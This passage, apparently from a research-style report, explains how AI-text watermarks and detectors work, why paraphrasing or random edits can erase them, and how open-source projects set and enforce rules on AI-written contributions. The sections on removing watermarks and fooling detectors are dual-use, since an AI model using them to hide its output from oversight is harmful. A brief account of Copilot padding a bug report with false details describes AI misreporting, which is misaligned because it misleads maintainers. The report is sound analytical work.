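*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token human text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a *z*-score of 30 / 7.1, or 4.2. About one human text in 90,000 would score this high.

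Suppose someone replaces half the words, treating each word as one token for simplicity. About 65 of the 100 remaining original words are green, and about 50 of the 100 new words will be green by chance. The expected green count is therefore 115 and the expected *z* is 2.1, which about one human text in 60 would reach. If a platform tested a million human texts, lowering the threshold from 4.2 to 2.1 would raise the expected number of false alarms from 11 to about 17,000.

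This case is favorable for the watermark because the new words form one block. Each list depends on the preceding word, so changing a word also scrambles the test for the next word. If the changes are scattered at random, only about a quarter of the words are unchanged and follow an unchanged word, and the expected *z* falls to about 1.1.

Longer texts compensate for this, because *z* grows with the square root of length. An 800-word text with half its words replaced in one block would again have an expected *z* of 4.2, while an unedited 50-word text would have an expected *z* of only 2.1. A watermark detector may therefore identify a long report after heavy editing but miss a short, unedited product review.

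### What Claude's watermark proves

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, watermarks text without a green list. The model draws several candidate words according to its usual probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine a series of pseudo-random scores for each candidate, and knockout rounds based on these scores eliminate candidates until one remains. Each choice depends on the key, but over many choices each word comes up about as often as it would without the watermark.

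Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives a simple form of the corresponding test. With *m* rounds of scores and *n* words, and *ḡ* as the average score,

*z* = (*ḡ* − ½) / √(1 / (4*mn*))

In human text, each score is like the toss of a fair coin. 200 words and 30 rounds give 6,000 tosses, so an average score of 52.7% is enough for a *z* of 4.2. The green-list test needed 65% because it had only 200 tosses.

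Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic introduced it to comply with the EU's AI Act and applies it worldwide. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on quality. When Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users, their ratings of it did not differ significantly from ratings of unwatermarked text.

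The watermark works only where the model could choose among several words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so that word can't carry any of the watermark. Code has the same problem because so much of it has to be exact. Anthropic expects most of the watermark in code to be in places such as comments, where the wording is arbitrary. Text watermarks will therefore do little to help a maintainer tell whether AI wrote a patch.

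A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved at some point. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it contains nothing that identifies the user. When the policy became public, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. Anthropic's explanation, two days later, suggests that the warning is right about translation but mostly wrong about tidying up. Claude chooses every word of a translation, but a proofread text may contain too few of Claude's words for anyone to detect a watermark.

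Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and the company's other current models. With some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the model's word-sampling settings. Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but the text detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. An open-source maintainer or a teacher with a suspicious essay may well lack access, and even with it could test only for Claude's watermark, because detecting another company's watermark requires a different key.

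### How well watermarks hold up

Images have far more room for a watermark than text. In a comparison of published results, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists SynthID-Image as surviving more than 99% of common edits. Stable Signature, another image scheme, remained detectable more than 90% of the time after heavy cropping. The paper rates green-list text watermarks as easily damaged by paraphrasing and SynthID-Text as moderately robust if the text is long.

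These figures mostly describe accidental damage. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed image and audio watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality, and expect state actors and organized criminals to be able to defeat every kind of mark. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that this is unavoidable. They assume that an attacker can tell whether an output is still good, and can make small random changes that usually keep it good. After enough changes, the output is effectively a random choice from all the good outputs, and no trace of the watermark remains.

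The proof depends on both assumptions and on an attacker willing to do the work. Most people who post AI images are not trying to hide anything, so a watermark that survives compression will still identify a lot of content. Anthropic instead replies that text is arguably no longer AI-generated once somebody has replaced every word. That is fair if a person did the rewriting, but less convincing if another model did.

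Some generators do not apply marks at all, which is the harder problem. Katz notes that Midjourney, a popular image generator, embeds no manifest, and Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no marks. People who run such a model on their own computer control the software that would add the marks.

### Searching the provider's own records

An AI company could also keep a private log of everything its model writes and search it when somebody asks about a text. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues compare this to a plagiarism checker and consider it a promising alternative to watermarking. Logging requires no hidden pattern in the text, even in short or factual passages, so it doesn't restrict the model's wording.

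In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested whether AI text could be identified by searching a database of 15 million model outputs. Their search found 80% to 97% of outputs that another model had paraphrased, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. A match would show that the provider's model had produced something very similar. Like a watermark, it would not show who had the ideas, since a person may have pasted in a draft and asked for corrections. The provider would also have to keep its customers' text, including text they might want deleted.

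Commercial reasons may also make companies reluctant to support detection. Knott and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that OpenAI had built an internal detector for ChatGPT's text that was "99.9% effective" on long enough passages, and had debated for two years whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of users reportedly said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported reliable detection and a rival did not.

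For pictures and recordings, a provider can store fingerprints instead of full copies. A fingerprint here is a hash designed to stay the same after small changes, unlike the hash in a C2PA manifest. This means different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. They see fingerprints as a tool for investigators rather than for labeling posts automatically.

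### Detectors and the base rate

A detector works without the AI company's cooperation. Developers train it on examples of human and AI work, and it then scores new content. Anthropic mentions two of the habits that text detectors can pick up: frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences like "this isn't X, it's Y".

Accuracy on its own says little about how far to trust a flag. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 texts and a detector catches 90% of them, or 45. If it also flags 1% of the 950 human texts, it makes 9.5 false accusations on average, and 83% of its flags are right. With a false-positive rate of 10%, there are 95 false accusations and only 32% of the flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of AI texts, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

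*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If AI wrote half the texts, 90% of the flags would be right even at the 10% false-positive rate. The same detector's flags are therefore less trustworthy at a school where few students use AI than on a website full of generated reviews. Using a detector on every text is also more dangerous than using it only on texts already under suspicion.

For images and video, Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on content that comes from known generators and hasn't been altered to fool them. If that means the detectors misclassify 5% of AI-made images and 5% of real ones, and 5% of all the images are AI-made, half of the flags will be wrong. They cite much lower figures for off-the-shelf image detectors, with fewer than 70% of flags correct on a difficult set of images. In one study of deliberate attacks, some detectors caught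 fewer than 30% of deepfakes. Training a detector on examples of attacks helps. In Microsoft's experiments, this reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%, but the next attack may be of a different kind. Young and colleagues also point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage.

Text detectors have improved a good deal. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source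 detector. The best, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero. It was the only one that could keep false positives below 0.5% without missing much more AI text, and it still worked on text altered by tools that disguise AI writing. The open-source detector did worst.

These results don't carry over automatically to newer models, or to groups of writers that the tests did not include. Mixed work is harder too. Katherine Thai and colleagues, some of them at Pangram, trained a model called EditLens (2025) to estimate how much AI had changed a text. Its score was 94.7 out of 100 when it sorted texts into two classes and 90.4 when it had to separate human, AI and mixed writing. (The score, called F1, combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found.)

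Hyunjae Suh and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors of AI-generated code performed poorly and did not generalize well. The best detector they built scored 82.55 on the same scale. At that level, a maintainer who rejects patches because a detector flags them will regularly reject human work. Code has less style to detect because programmers follow shared conventions and formatting tools remove many of the remaining personal habits.

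### Is detection doomed in the long run?

Models learn to imitate human writing, so a perfect imitation would leave a detector nothing to find. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues made this argument precise in 2023. They measure the difference between AI and human writing by the total variation distance, *D*, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They measure a detector by the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, which is 50% for pure guessing. No detector can do better than

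½ + *D* − *D*²/2

If *D* is 0.2, the limit is 68%.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that *D* depends on how much text there is. If one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, the best guess about which one is being tossed will be right 60% of the time after one toss and about 98% of the time after 100. In the same way, many sentences from one source can reveal a difference that is invisible in any one of them.

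Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different cases. The reply works for a long essay or an account's whole history, if one source wrote all of it. It helps less with a short bug report or a document in which a person and a model wrote alternate sentences. Watermarks avoid this limit because the key makes AI text differ from human text by design, however good the imitation is.

### What a missing mark shows

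*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". That is a good working rule, but a missing manifest can still be some evidence about whether AI made an image. How much depends on what share of AI images keep their marks and what share of real images have marks of their own.

Suppose 20% of the images on a website are AI-made, 60% of those still carry an AI mark, and no real photographs are signed. Then 8 of every 88 unmarked images are AI-made, so a missing mark lowers the chance that an image is AI-made from 20% to 9%. If only 10% of the AI images keep their marks, the chance drops only to 18%, and a missing mark provides almost no evidence of the image's origin.

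Suppose that cameras sign photographs too, and that 90% of real photographs keep their records, so only 8 of every 80 lack one. If 60% of AI images still keep their marks, 8 of every 20 lack them. Half of all unmarked images are then AI-made, and a missing record is a good reason for suspicion. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) likewise argues that to deter people from removing metadata, a platform would have to treat its absence as suspicious, so the tools would have to cover all content, synthetic or not.

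Universal signing of photographs is a long way off. Google, Sony, Canon and Leica sell devices that sign them, but Katz notes that Apple has not committed to the standard. Treating unsigned images as suspect would also hurt honest people with older phones, as well as witnesses who remove metadata that could identify them.

Averages over all images also hide the case that matters most for rules about deception, in which someone who wants to fool people chooses a generator that adds no marks. If hardly any deceptive AI images ever had a mark, a missing mark doesn't help identify them, even if most other AI content is reliably marked.

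Katz suggests that courts look at the individual file instead. A missing manifest means little for a video from an unknown phone that has passed through three social networks. It means more if one side in a lawsuit offers what it calls the original file from a camera that signs everything by default, and can't explain why the manifest is missing.

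## What do software projects require of AI-written code?

Most open-source projects that have a policy on AI accept AI-written code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* found that 83.3% of 281 policies permit or encourage AI in code contributions, while 14.9% forbid it. Projects that allow it usually set conditions. Of the 281 policies, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the code. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4% make contributors explicitly responsible for the result.

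These are percentages of policies, and most projects may not have one. The researchers searched 2,000 of the most popular repositories on GitHub and found a policy in only 245, or about 12%. They then added 36 policies from well-known projects and organizations such as the Linux kernel. They searched three kinds of files for keywords, so they could have missed rules kept on a website or a mailing list. The sample also leaves out little-known projects. Each researcher classified a third of the policies, and when two of them independently classified the same 30, they agreed on 90% of their judgments.

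Projects are stricter about AI-written conversation than about AI-written code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI in comments and discussions, twice the share that permit it. For bug and security reports, 14.6% forbid AI, 15.7% permit it, and the rest give no guidance.

Yang and colleagues had a smaller sample but looked more closely at projects' reasons. They screened the 800 most-starred repositories, found 37 with rules about AI contributions, and followed links from those to 30 more. They classified 14 of these 67 projects as prohibitionist, 40 as relying on AI-specific conditions and 13 as relying on ordinary quality standards. Following links helps find rare policies, but it favors projects whose maintainers read and copy each other's rules, and the researchers warn against treating the counts as estimates of how common each approach is. The categories also overlap, since 43% of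 the projects that rely on conditions also exclude some AI work outright, such as fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports.

### Projects that refuse AI code

Until December 2026, the developers of QEMU, a program that emulates one kind of computer on another, declined any contribution that they knew or suspected to contain AI output. QEMU contributors certify their right to submit code by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to every change. QEMU's *Code provenance* based the ban on the difficulty of certifying that right for a model's output. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of the patch.

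QEMU's developers began to reconsider in May. Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel* argued that the legal questions were still open but that the risk looked smaller, because projects that accept AI code had not run into serious legal trouble. The draft allowed AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. If any of this turned out to copy somebody else's code, the developers could remove it fairly easily. Using AI for core code, which other parts of the program depend on, would need a maintainer's agreement in advance.

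Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that last exception. If the limits are meant to save reviewers' time, a maintainer willing to do the extra work can reasonably waive them, but a single maintainer shouldn't be able to waive limits meant to let QEMU remove tainted code, because the whole project bears that risk. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could judge whether code was so specific to QEMU that it was unlikely to be a copy. Maydell also had doubts about AI-written documentation, because code has to compile and pass its tests, whereas only a human reader will notice that documentation is wrong.

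QEMU ended its ban on AI-generated code in December, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). It now accepts such code if contributors mark it and take responsibility for it. The developers postponed a decision on large changes because they could not agree. Contributors must still write their own messages to maintainers, though they may use AI to correct the grammar.

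The developers of NetBSD, an operating system, restrict AI code for a similar reason. They presume that a model's output is "tainted", and nobody may commit it without written approval from the project's core team. Yang and colleagues studied this version of the rule in February 2026. RedMonk, an analyst firm, connects the rule to NetBSD's license, which lets people reuse the code with few conditions. If a model reproduced code with a more demanding license, NetBSD could no longer offer those terms. NetBSD's rule avoids Maydell's objection because the core team decides on exceptions.

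The programming language Zig has a broader ban that covers both code and prose, and it was still in place when Hora and colleagues collected project policies. Zig's maintainers complained that GitHub's Copilot had expanded a user's simple bug description into several paragraphs and added false information. They moved the project from GitHub to another host, Codeberg, where they expected fewer violations because GitHub promotes its AI tools heavily.

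Several other projects have also moved away from bans. In August, the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). In November, Libreboot, which makes startup software for computers, replaced its total ban on AI code with a policy of reducing it and allowing exceptions (Linuxiac, 2026, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*). But *Add QEP428*, by nyalldawson, proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS in autumn 2026.

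Hora and colleagues see no general trend toward restriction. They compare the 83.3% of policies they classified as permissive with the 78% of 118 policies in an earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). But part of the increase may come from a change in definition, because the earlier study contrasted permissive policies with those that discourage AI, whereas the later study contrasted them with those that forbid it. The policies that the earlier study counted as discouraging AI included that of the social network Mastodon, which "generally" does not encourage AI-assisted contributions.

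Projects also revise their policies quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, of which 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised 51% of them. In the 31 cases where maintainers explained the change, they were most often tightening quality controls (8) or improving disclosure rules (7), and only three changes restricted AI use further.

### Conditions and ordinary standards

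Projects that accept AI code on conditions usually want to know that a person understands it. CloudNativePG, a tool for running databases, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code checker, say they do not want to spend a review "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". FreeCAD, a design program, recommends that contributors not use AI at all, refuses raw AI output, and requires contributors to explain their design decisions. The llama.cpp project restricts AI to an assistive role.

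The Rust programming language project adopted conditions on LLM use for its main repository in August 2026. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, complains about people who copy a reviewer's questions into a model and paste back the answers, since the reviewer could have asked the model directly. Nelson also lists uses that respected the community, such as translating a message that somebody had drafted in their own language. Before the policy, Rust's moderators had set up dedicated channels for AI submissions, which conflicted with the project's aim of transparency. A written policy does not necessarily end disputes about AI use. According to Hora and colleagues, developers of the compiler project LLVM have argued publicly about how their AI policy fits with their code of conduct.

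Projects that put quality first try to avoid separate rules for AI. Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, describes its position as "Not a moral stance. Not a ban." Its maintainers see the bottleneck as reviewing code rather than writing it, so they want focused changes from people who will take responsibility for them. curl, another quality-first project, has the same rules for contributions made with or without AI.

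Someone who submits a good patch without disclosing that they used AI breaks a rule at llama.cpp but not at curl. Hora and Robbes found that Oh My Zsh also asks contributors to mention any meaningful use of AI, so its policy is less clear-cut than its slogan suggests. *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, 2026) presents a guide from Red Hat's open-source program office, which similarly recommends putting human accountability ahead of banning particular tools.

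### Where the disclosure goes

Of the 105 places for disclosure that Hora and colleagues found in policies, 68 were the pull request description and 28 were the commit message. A reviewer will see either one. But the description normally stays on the hosting site, while the commit message is part of the project's history and is copied with the code, so it is more useful to someone tracing a fault years later.

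Disclosures in commit messages are usually trailers, lines at the end with a fixed name, a colon and a value. Software can easily search for a trailer such as "Signed-off-by", but projects have not agreed on a name for the AI-use trailer or on what it should contain.

| Project | What the contributor should disclose |
|---|---|
| RustPython | The tool and the extent of its use, with an "Assisted-by" trailer and no "Co-authored-by" trailer |
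| Apache Kafka | AI use, in a "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or similar trailer |
| QEMU | What AI was used for, in an "AI-used-for" trailer |
| Deno | AI use, in the pull request description |
| ClickHouse | Nothing, though contributors may volunteer it |
| requests | No AI co-author tags, which the contributor must remove |

Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" trailer by default. This satisfies Kafka, whose maintainers use the trailer as a record of how the code was made, but it breaks the rules of RustPython and of requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The requests maintainers tell contributors to remove the trailer and "take full ownership of every line". They seem to think that crediting a model as co-author weakens the contributor's responsibility.

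Projects also disagree about naming the tool. Of the 122 requirements about content in the policies, 40 are for the tool's name and only nine are for the model version. The Linux kernel project stopped requiring the model's name, to avoid giving software companies free advertising. In October 2026, Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relayed a report that the kernel's maintainers had also dropped the requirement to declare AI use. It is unclear whether this change applies to everyone, because the headline mentions only maintainers while the report refers to "people".

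Bonzini's draft for QEMU had contributors state what they used AI for instead of naming the product, which was meant to be more useful to reviewers. A contributor could write "AI-used-for: tests, docs" or "AI-used-for: code (refactoring)", and could leave out autocomplete. These labels help reviewers decide what to read closely. They would be less helpful for tracing one model's repeated mistakes, because nobody could search for that model's work.

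### How much AI use counts

Many policies require disclosure only for "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" AI use, and contributors can disagree in good faith about what these words mean. The Godot game engine project defines substantial code by its amount and complexity, the contributor's experience, the part of the engine it affects and the risk of merging it. The project treats a change of fewer than 15 lines as trivial unless there is reason to think otherwise.

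Godot's maintainers justify the threshold partly by saying that such short changes generally can't be subject to copyright. A line count makes some sense for judging copyright, but it is a poor guide to quality, since a single wrong line can expose users' data. The other factors in the definition cover such cases but make the rule less precise. QEMU's draft limit of 20 lines instead determined which AI-written fixes contributors could submit at all.

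Other projects ask contributors to choose from three levels. PicoClaw, an AI assistant whose developers built much of it with AI and encourage others to do the same, uses these:

- **Fully AI-generated:** AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** AI produced a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led the work, with suggestions from AI or no AI at all.

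Kornia, the computer-vision library, also has three levels but defines them differently: work done without AI, work done with AI assistance, and work mostly produced by an agent. A patch written with a little autocomplete is "mostly human-written" at PicoClaw and "AI-assisted" at Kornia, so anyone comparing the two projects' records would first have to merge categories. Kornia's maintainers acknowledge that the line between assisted and generated work is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong category.

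The data-science project shap instructs its coding agent, Claude, to log whether it worked independently, followed a user's directions or only gave advice. Contributors then don't have to remember who wrote what after a long session. The log covers only work done with Claude under those instructions, so it misses work done with other tools.

### Acting on a suspicion

Maintainers usually have no proof that AI wrote a patch. Berrangé, who proposed QEMU's ban in 2023, wrote that the project would not "knowingly" accept AI code, since reviewers ultimately have to trust what contributors say about a patch's origins. The ban was meant partly to shift legal risk, which it can do even if nobody ever catches a violation. If someone lied, QEMU could show that it had stated its requirements and that the contributor had broken them.

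A ban can also influence people who would never be caught. Petridis (2026) argues in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that such policies are meant to shape social norms. RedMonk considers enforcement largely symbolic but sees similar benefits, including discouraging casual contributors who have no interest in the project. When Gentoo, another version of Linux, banned AI contributions in 2024, Michał Górny, who had proposed the ban, called it a good PR move because many users appreciated the old approach to software. A ban still doesn't stop contributors who are willing to lie from submitting AI code, so it offers little to a project that needs to be certain about its code's legal status.

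When maintainers act, they often do so on suspicion alone. The maintainers of Flink, a data-processing system, close pull requests that look AI-generated and unrefined. The signs they list, such as long blocks of prose and tests that don't exercise the change, are mostly defects regardless of who wrote them. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database, may hide comments without notice if they believe AI wrote them. Careful contributors can avoid the defects on Flink's list, but they have little control over whether a maintainer believes they used AI.

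*Human Responsible* (2026), a template from AI Contribution Policies that projects can adopt, lets contributors use any tool privately but bans notes about AI in their submissions. Contributors must write every message themselves and be able to explain the code line by line. A maintainer who believes that AI generated a contribution may close it without a detailed explanation. The template includes an apology in advance for the times when maintainers are wrong. It also welcomes imperfect English, which may reassure people who would otherwise polish their writing with AI and attract suspicion.

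The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label a submission "maybe automated" if it seems to come entirely from an agent. The submission closes after three days unless a real person replies. Replying takes a wrongly suspected person a few minutes. An agent could write a reply too, so the method mainly removes submissions that nobody is paying attention to.

Ghostty, a terminal program, goes much further. Its maintainers block future contributions from people who submit clearly AI-made bad work, and add them to a public list that other projects may consult. Sharing the list saves other maintainers work, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose each submission from an honest contributor has a 2% chance of being wrongly judged as low-quality AI output. After 20 submissions, the chance of at least one wrong judgment is about 33%. Without a shared list, the contributor would lose one patch or access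 to one project, but with it they could lose access to several.

The rates of wrongful accusations and undisclosed AI use in open source are largely unknown. Researchers can learn little about either from closed pull requests, because accused contributors may leave whether or not they used AI. Yang and colleagues suggest that researchers also measure whether disclosure biases maintainers against contributors.

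### Keeping low-quality work out

Some countermeasures depend less on guessing the origin of a particular patch. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures, 26 of which prohibit autonomous agents, which open pull requests without a person directing each step. The Python project attrs allows "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools". llama.cpp's contribution guidelines directly instruct agents operating without human oversight to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. Such an instruction takes maintainers almost no effort to write, but it works only on agents that read the file and follow it.

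Other projects restrict who may contribute or when. Docusaurus, a website builder, requires contributors to discuss significant changes before submitting them, after it received unrequested features of a thousand lines. In August 2025, Ghostty's maintainers began requiring contributors to disclose AI use. By January 2026, they allowed AI-generated contributions only from maintainers or for issues the project had already accepted. Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, called the policy "an anti-idiot stance" and stressed that many of the maintainers use AI every day.

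Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing tool tldraw, closed the project to all outside pull requests in January 2026. Ruiz had been using AI to turn hasty notes into issues, some of which contained made-up details. Contributors gave the issues to their own AI tools, which wrote patches for problems that did not exist. Ruiz also asked why a project should want code from outsiders if writing it is now the easy part. The closure was supposed to last until GitHub offered better controls. By June, enough projects had stopped or restricted direct code contributions from outsiders that RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), which tracks 86 organizations, added a section for them.

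Such restrictions also affect newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that issues marked as good for beginners used to attract ambitious young engineers, some of whom stayed, but now attract a flood of poor AI-written patches within a day. At least one project has responded by prohibiting AI only on easy issues that come with instructions. Even a perfect AI-written fix uses up a task that the maintainers had set aside for someone to learn from, so better tests would not solve this problem.

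### curl's bug bounty

curl had a problem with security reports. It paid people who found vulnerabilities, and AI made it easier to produce a convincing report of one that did not exist. RedMonk recounts how the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, began complaining about such reports in January 2024. By mid-2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of submissions were AI slop and that only 5% of that year's submissions had identified genuine vulnerabilities.

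In May 2025, curl added a checkbox requiring reporters to disclose AI use, but it didn't help. Even perfect disclosure would probably have had a limited effect, because by Stenberg's estimate most of the reports that wasted the team's time were not AI slop. If none of the slop was genuine and curl could have rejected all of it unread, only about 6% of the remaining reports would have been genuine, compared with 5% of all reports.

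Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026, after six years and $86,000 in payments. The decision was finally prompted by seven submissions in sixteen hours, some of which described real bugs but none a vulnerability. He said the money gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems. Removing it reduced that incentive for everyone, without anyone having to work out who had used AI. It may also have discouraged some honest researchers.

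curl kept accepting security reports without paying for them. As of February 2026, its guidelines advised reporters to verify a problem and write the report themselves instead of pasting in AI output, and its maintainers immediately banned anyone who submitted a made-up report. They had good reason not to refuse AI-assisted findings altogether. Joshua Rogers had sent Stenberg a long list of possible problems found with AI tools, which led to fixes for fifty real bugs.

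QEMU's experience later in 2026 shows that better bug reports can still be hard to assess. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a sharp rise in reports from about March, including 120 seemingly valid issues that one account filed within minutes. The reports have become more plausible and usually include a working test case. One ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a custom test program to show that QEMU can stop abruptly when it receives corrupted data while a virtual machine is being moved. Bennée could not tell whether this mattered and thought an expert would have to decide.

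QEMU asks people to be open about using AI for bug reports, but most of Bennée's advice concerns the report itself. Bennée advises reporters to cut speculation, use QEMU's existing test tools and propose a fix, which is often quicker to understand than a description of the bug. They should also concentrate on parts of the program that they use. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues are in areas without enough maintainers, so even a correct report there may never lead to a fix.

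## Does knowing that AI wrote the code change how people review it?

A disclosure rule improves review only if reviewers use the information well. A reviewer who learns that AI wrote a patch might check it more carefully, mark it down unfairly, or review it exactly as before. The first two are easy to confuse because both can lead the reviewer to reject more buggy patches. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 patches, 20 of which have a bug, and without labels rejects 10 buggy patches and 8 sound ones. If labels make the reviewer more careful, the totals might become 14 buggy and 8 sound. If labels only make the reviewer more suspicious, they might become 14 and 24. The reviewer rejects four more buggy patches in both cases, but in the second also rejects 16 more sound ones.

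An experiment can separate these effects by showing people the same code under different labels, and by including both sound and faulty code. Most experiments so far do only part of this.

### Finding errors

The best evidence that labels help comes from a small laboratory experiment reported in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code from GitHub's Copilot, and told half the participants that Copilot had written it. That group fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the others. It did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

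The informed group also reported more effort, and an eye tracker recorded more time with their eyes resting on one spot, a common sign of mental effort. They seemed to jump around the code more to trace how its parts fitted together, though the evidence for this was weaker. One participant explained that they would concentrate on the logic of AI-written code because they doubted that Copilot could handle anything complicated. A label can therefore help reviewers decide where to look, but only while their idea of AI's typical mistakes is up to date, and models have improved a great deal since this study.

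Participants who weren't shown the label often didn't realize that AI had written the code, so the label gave people information they lacked. But every program contained a bug, and all participants knew that their job was to find and fix errors, so the study cannot show whether a label would also lead people to reject or rewrite sound code. Participants also had 20 minutes per program to run and edit the code, whereas many reviewers mainly read it.

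*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to ordinary review. On GitHub, someone taking part in a code review can propose a small revision, which others can accept with one click. The researchers asked 385 participants to accept or reject such a revision. They varied whether the label credited a human or an AI, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was correct.

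The labels had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but the complexity of the code did. People accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and there was no good evidence that the label changed this. A project that wants to merge fewer bugs might therefore gain more by asking for simpler changes than by asking who wrote them. However, the experiment used single revisions, and reviewers may treat a whole pull request from an AI agent differently.

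An average effect near zero could also hide opposite reactions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyzes practitioners' comments, describes some reviewers paying less attention to polished AI code and approving it faster, while skeptics examine it in more depth and take longer. If labels work the same way, an experiment that averages over both groups could find no effect even though many people changed how they reviewed.

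### The penalty for admitting it

Stigma is one reason contributors may not disclose AI use. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI.

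*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when reviewers knew the engineer had used AI. The rating fell by 0.83 points for female engineers and 0.41 for male engineers. Reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves deducted 0.90 points, while those who had adopted it made no significant deduction. Men who did not use AI were the harshest, rating women 1.79 points lower for using it.

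The penalty fell on the engineer, since ratings of the code did not differ significantly. Part of this penalty may be reasonable. In HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*, the researchers explain that using technology suggests someone could not do the task independently. If AI wrote some of the code, good code is weaker evidence of the engineer's own skill. But this doesn't explain why the penalty for the same code was twice as large for women as for men.

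The experiment cannot show whether lower opinions of an engineer lead to more rejected patches. They could still affect promotions, or how much patience a reviewer has next time. Engineers who expect a penalty also seem to avoid AI. In a related survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected a minimal penalty had adopted the company's AI coding tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. (People who dislike the tool may also be more inclined to expect a penalty, so the expectation need not be the cause.)

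Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar penalty outside programming. Their 2025 paper reports thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, with more than 5,000 participants according to the news site Verdict. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even if the AI had only proofread the work. The penalty was smaller but still present among people who liked technology.

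*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, a University of Arizona account of this research for general readers, warns that AI use erodes trust even more when it is exposed later than when it is disclosed. The experiments measured trust in people, so they provide little evidence about how a reviewer would treat a particular patch.

An older study did look at decisions about code. According to Rahman and colleagues, Yu Huang and colleagues (2020) used brain imaging and eye tracking while 37 students reviewed pull requests that the researchers had attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted slightly fewer of the pull requests attributed to a machine. The machine was presented as an automated repair tool of a kind that predates language models, so the result may be weak evidence about attitudes to current coding agents.

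### No penalty at Microsoft

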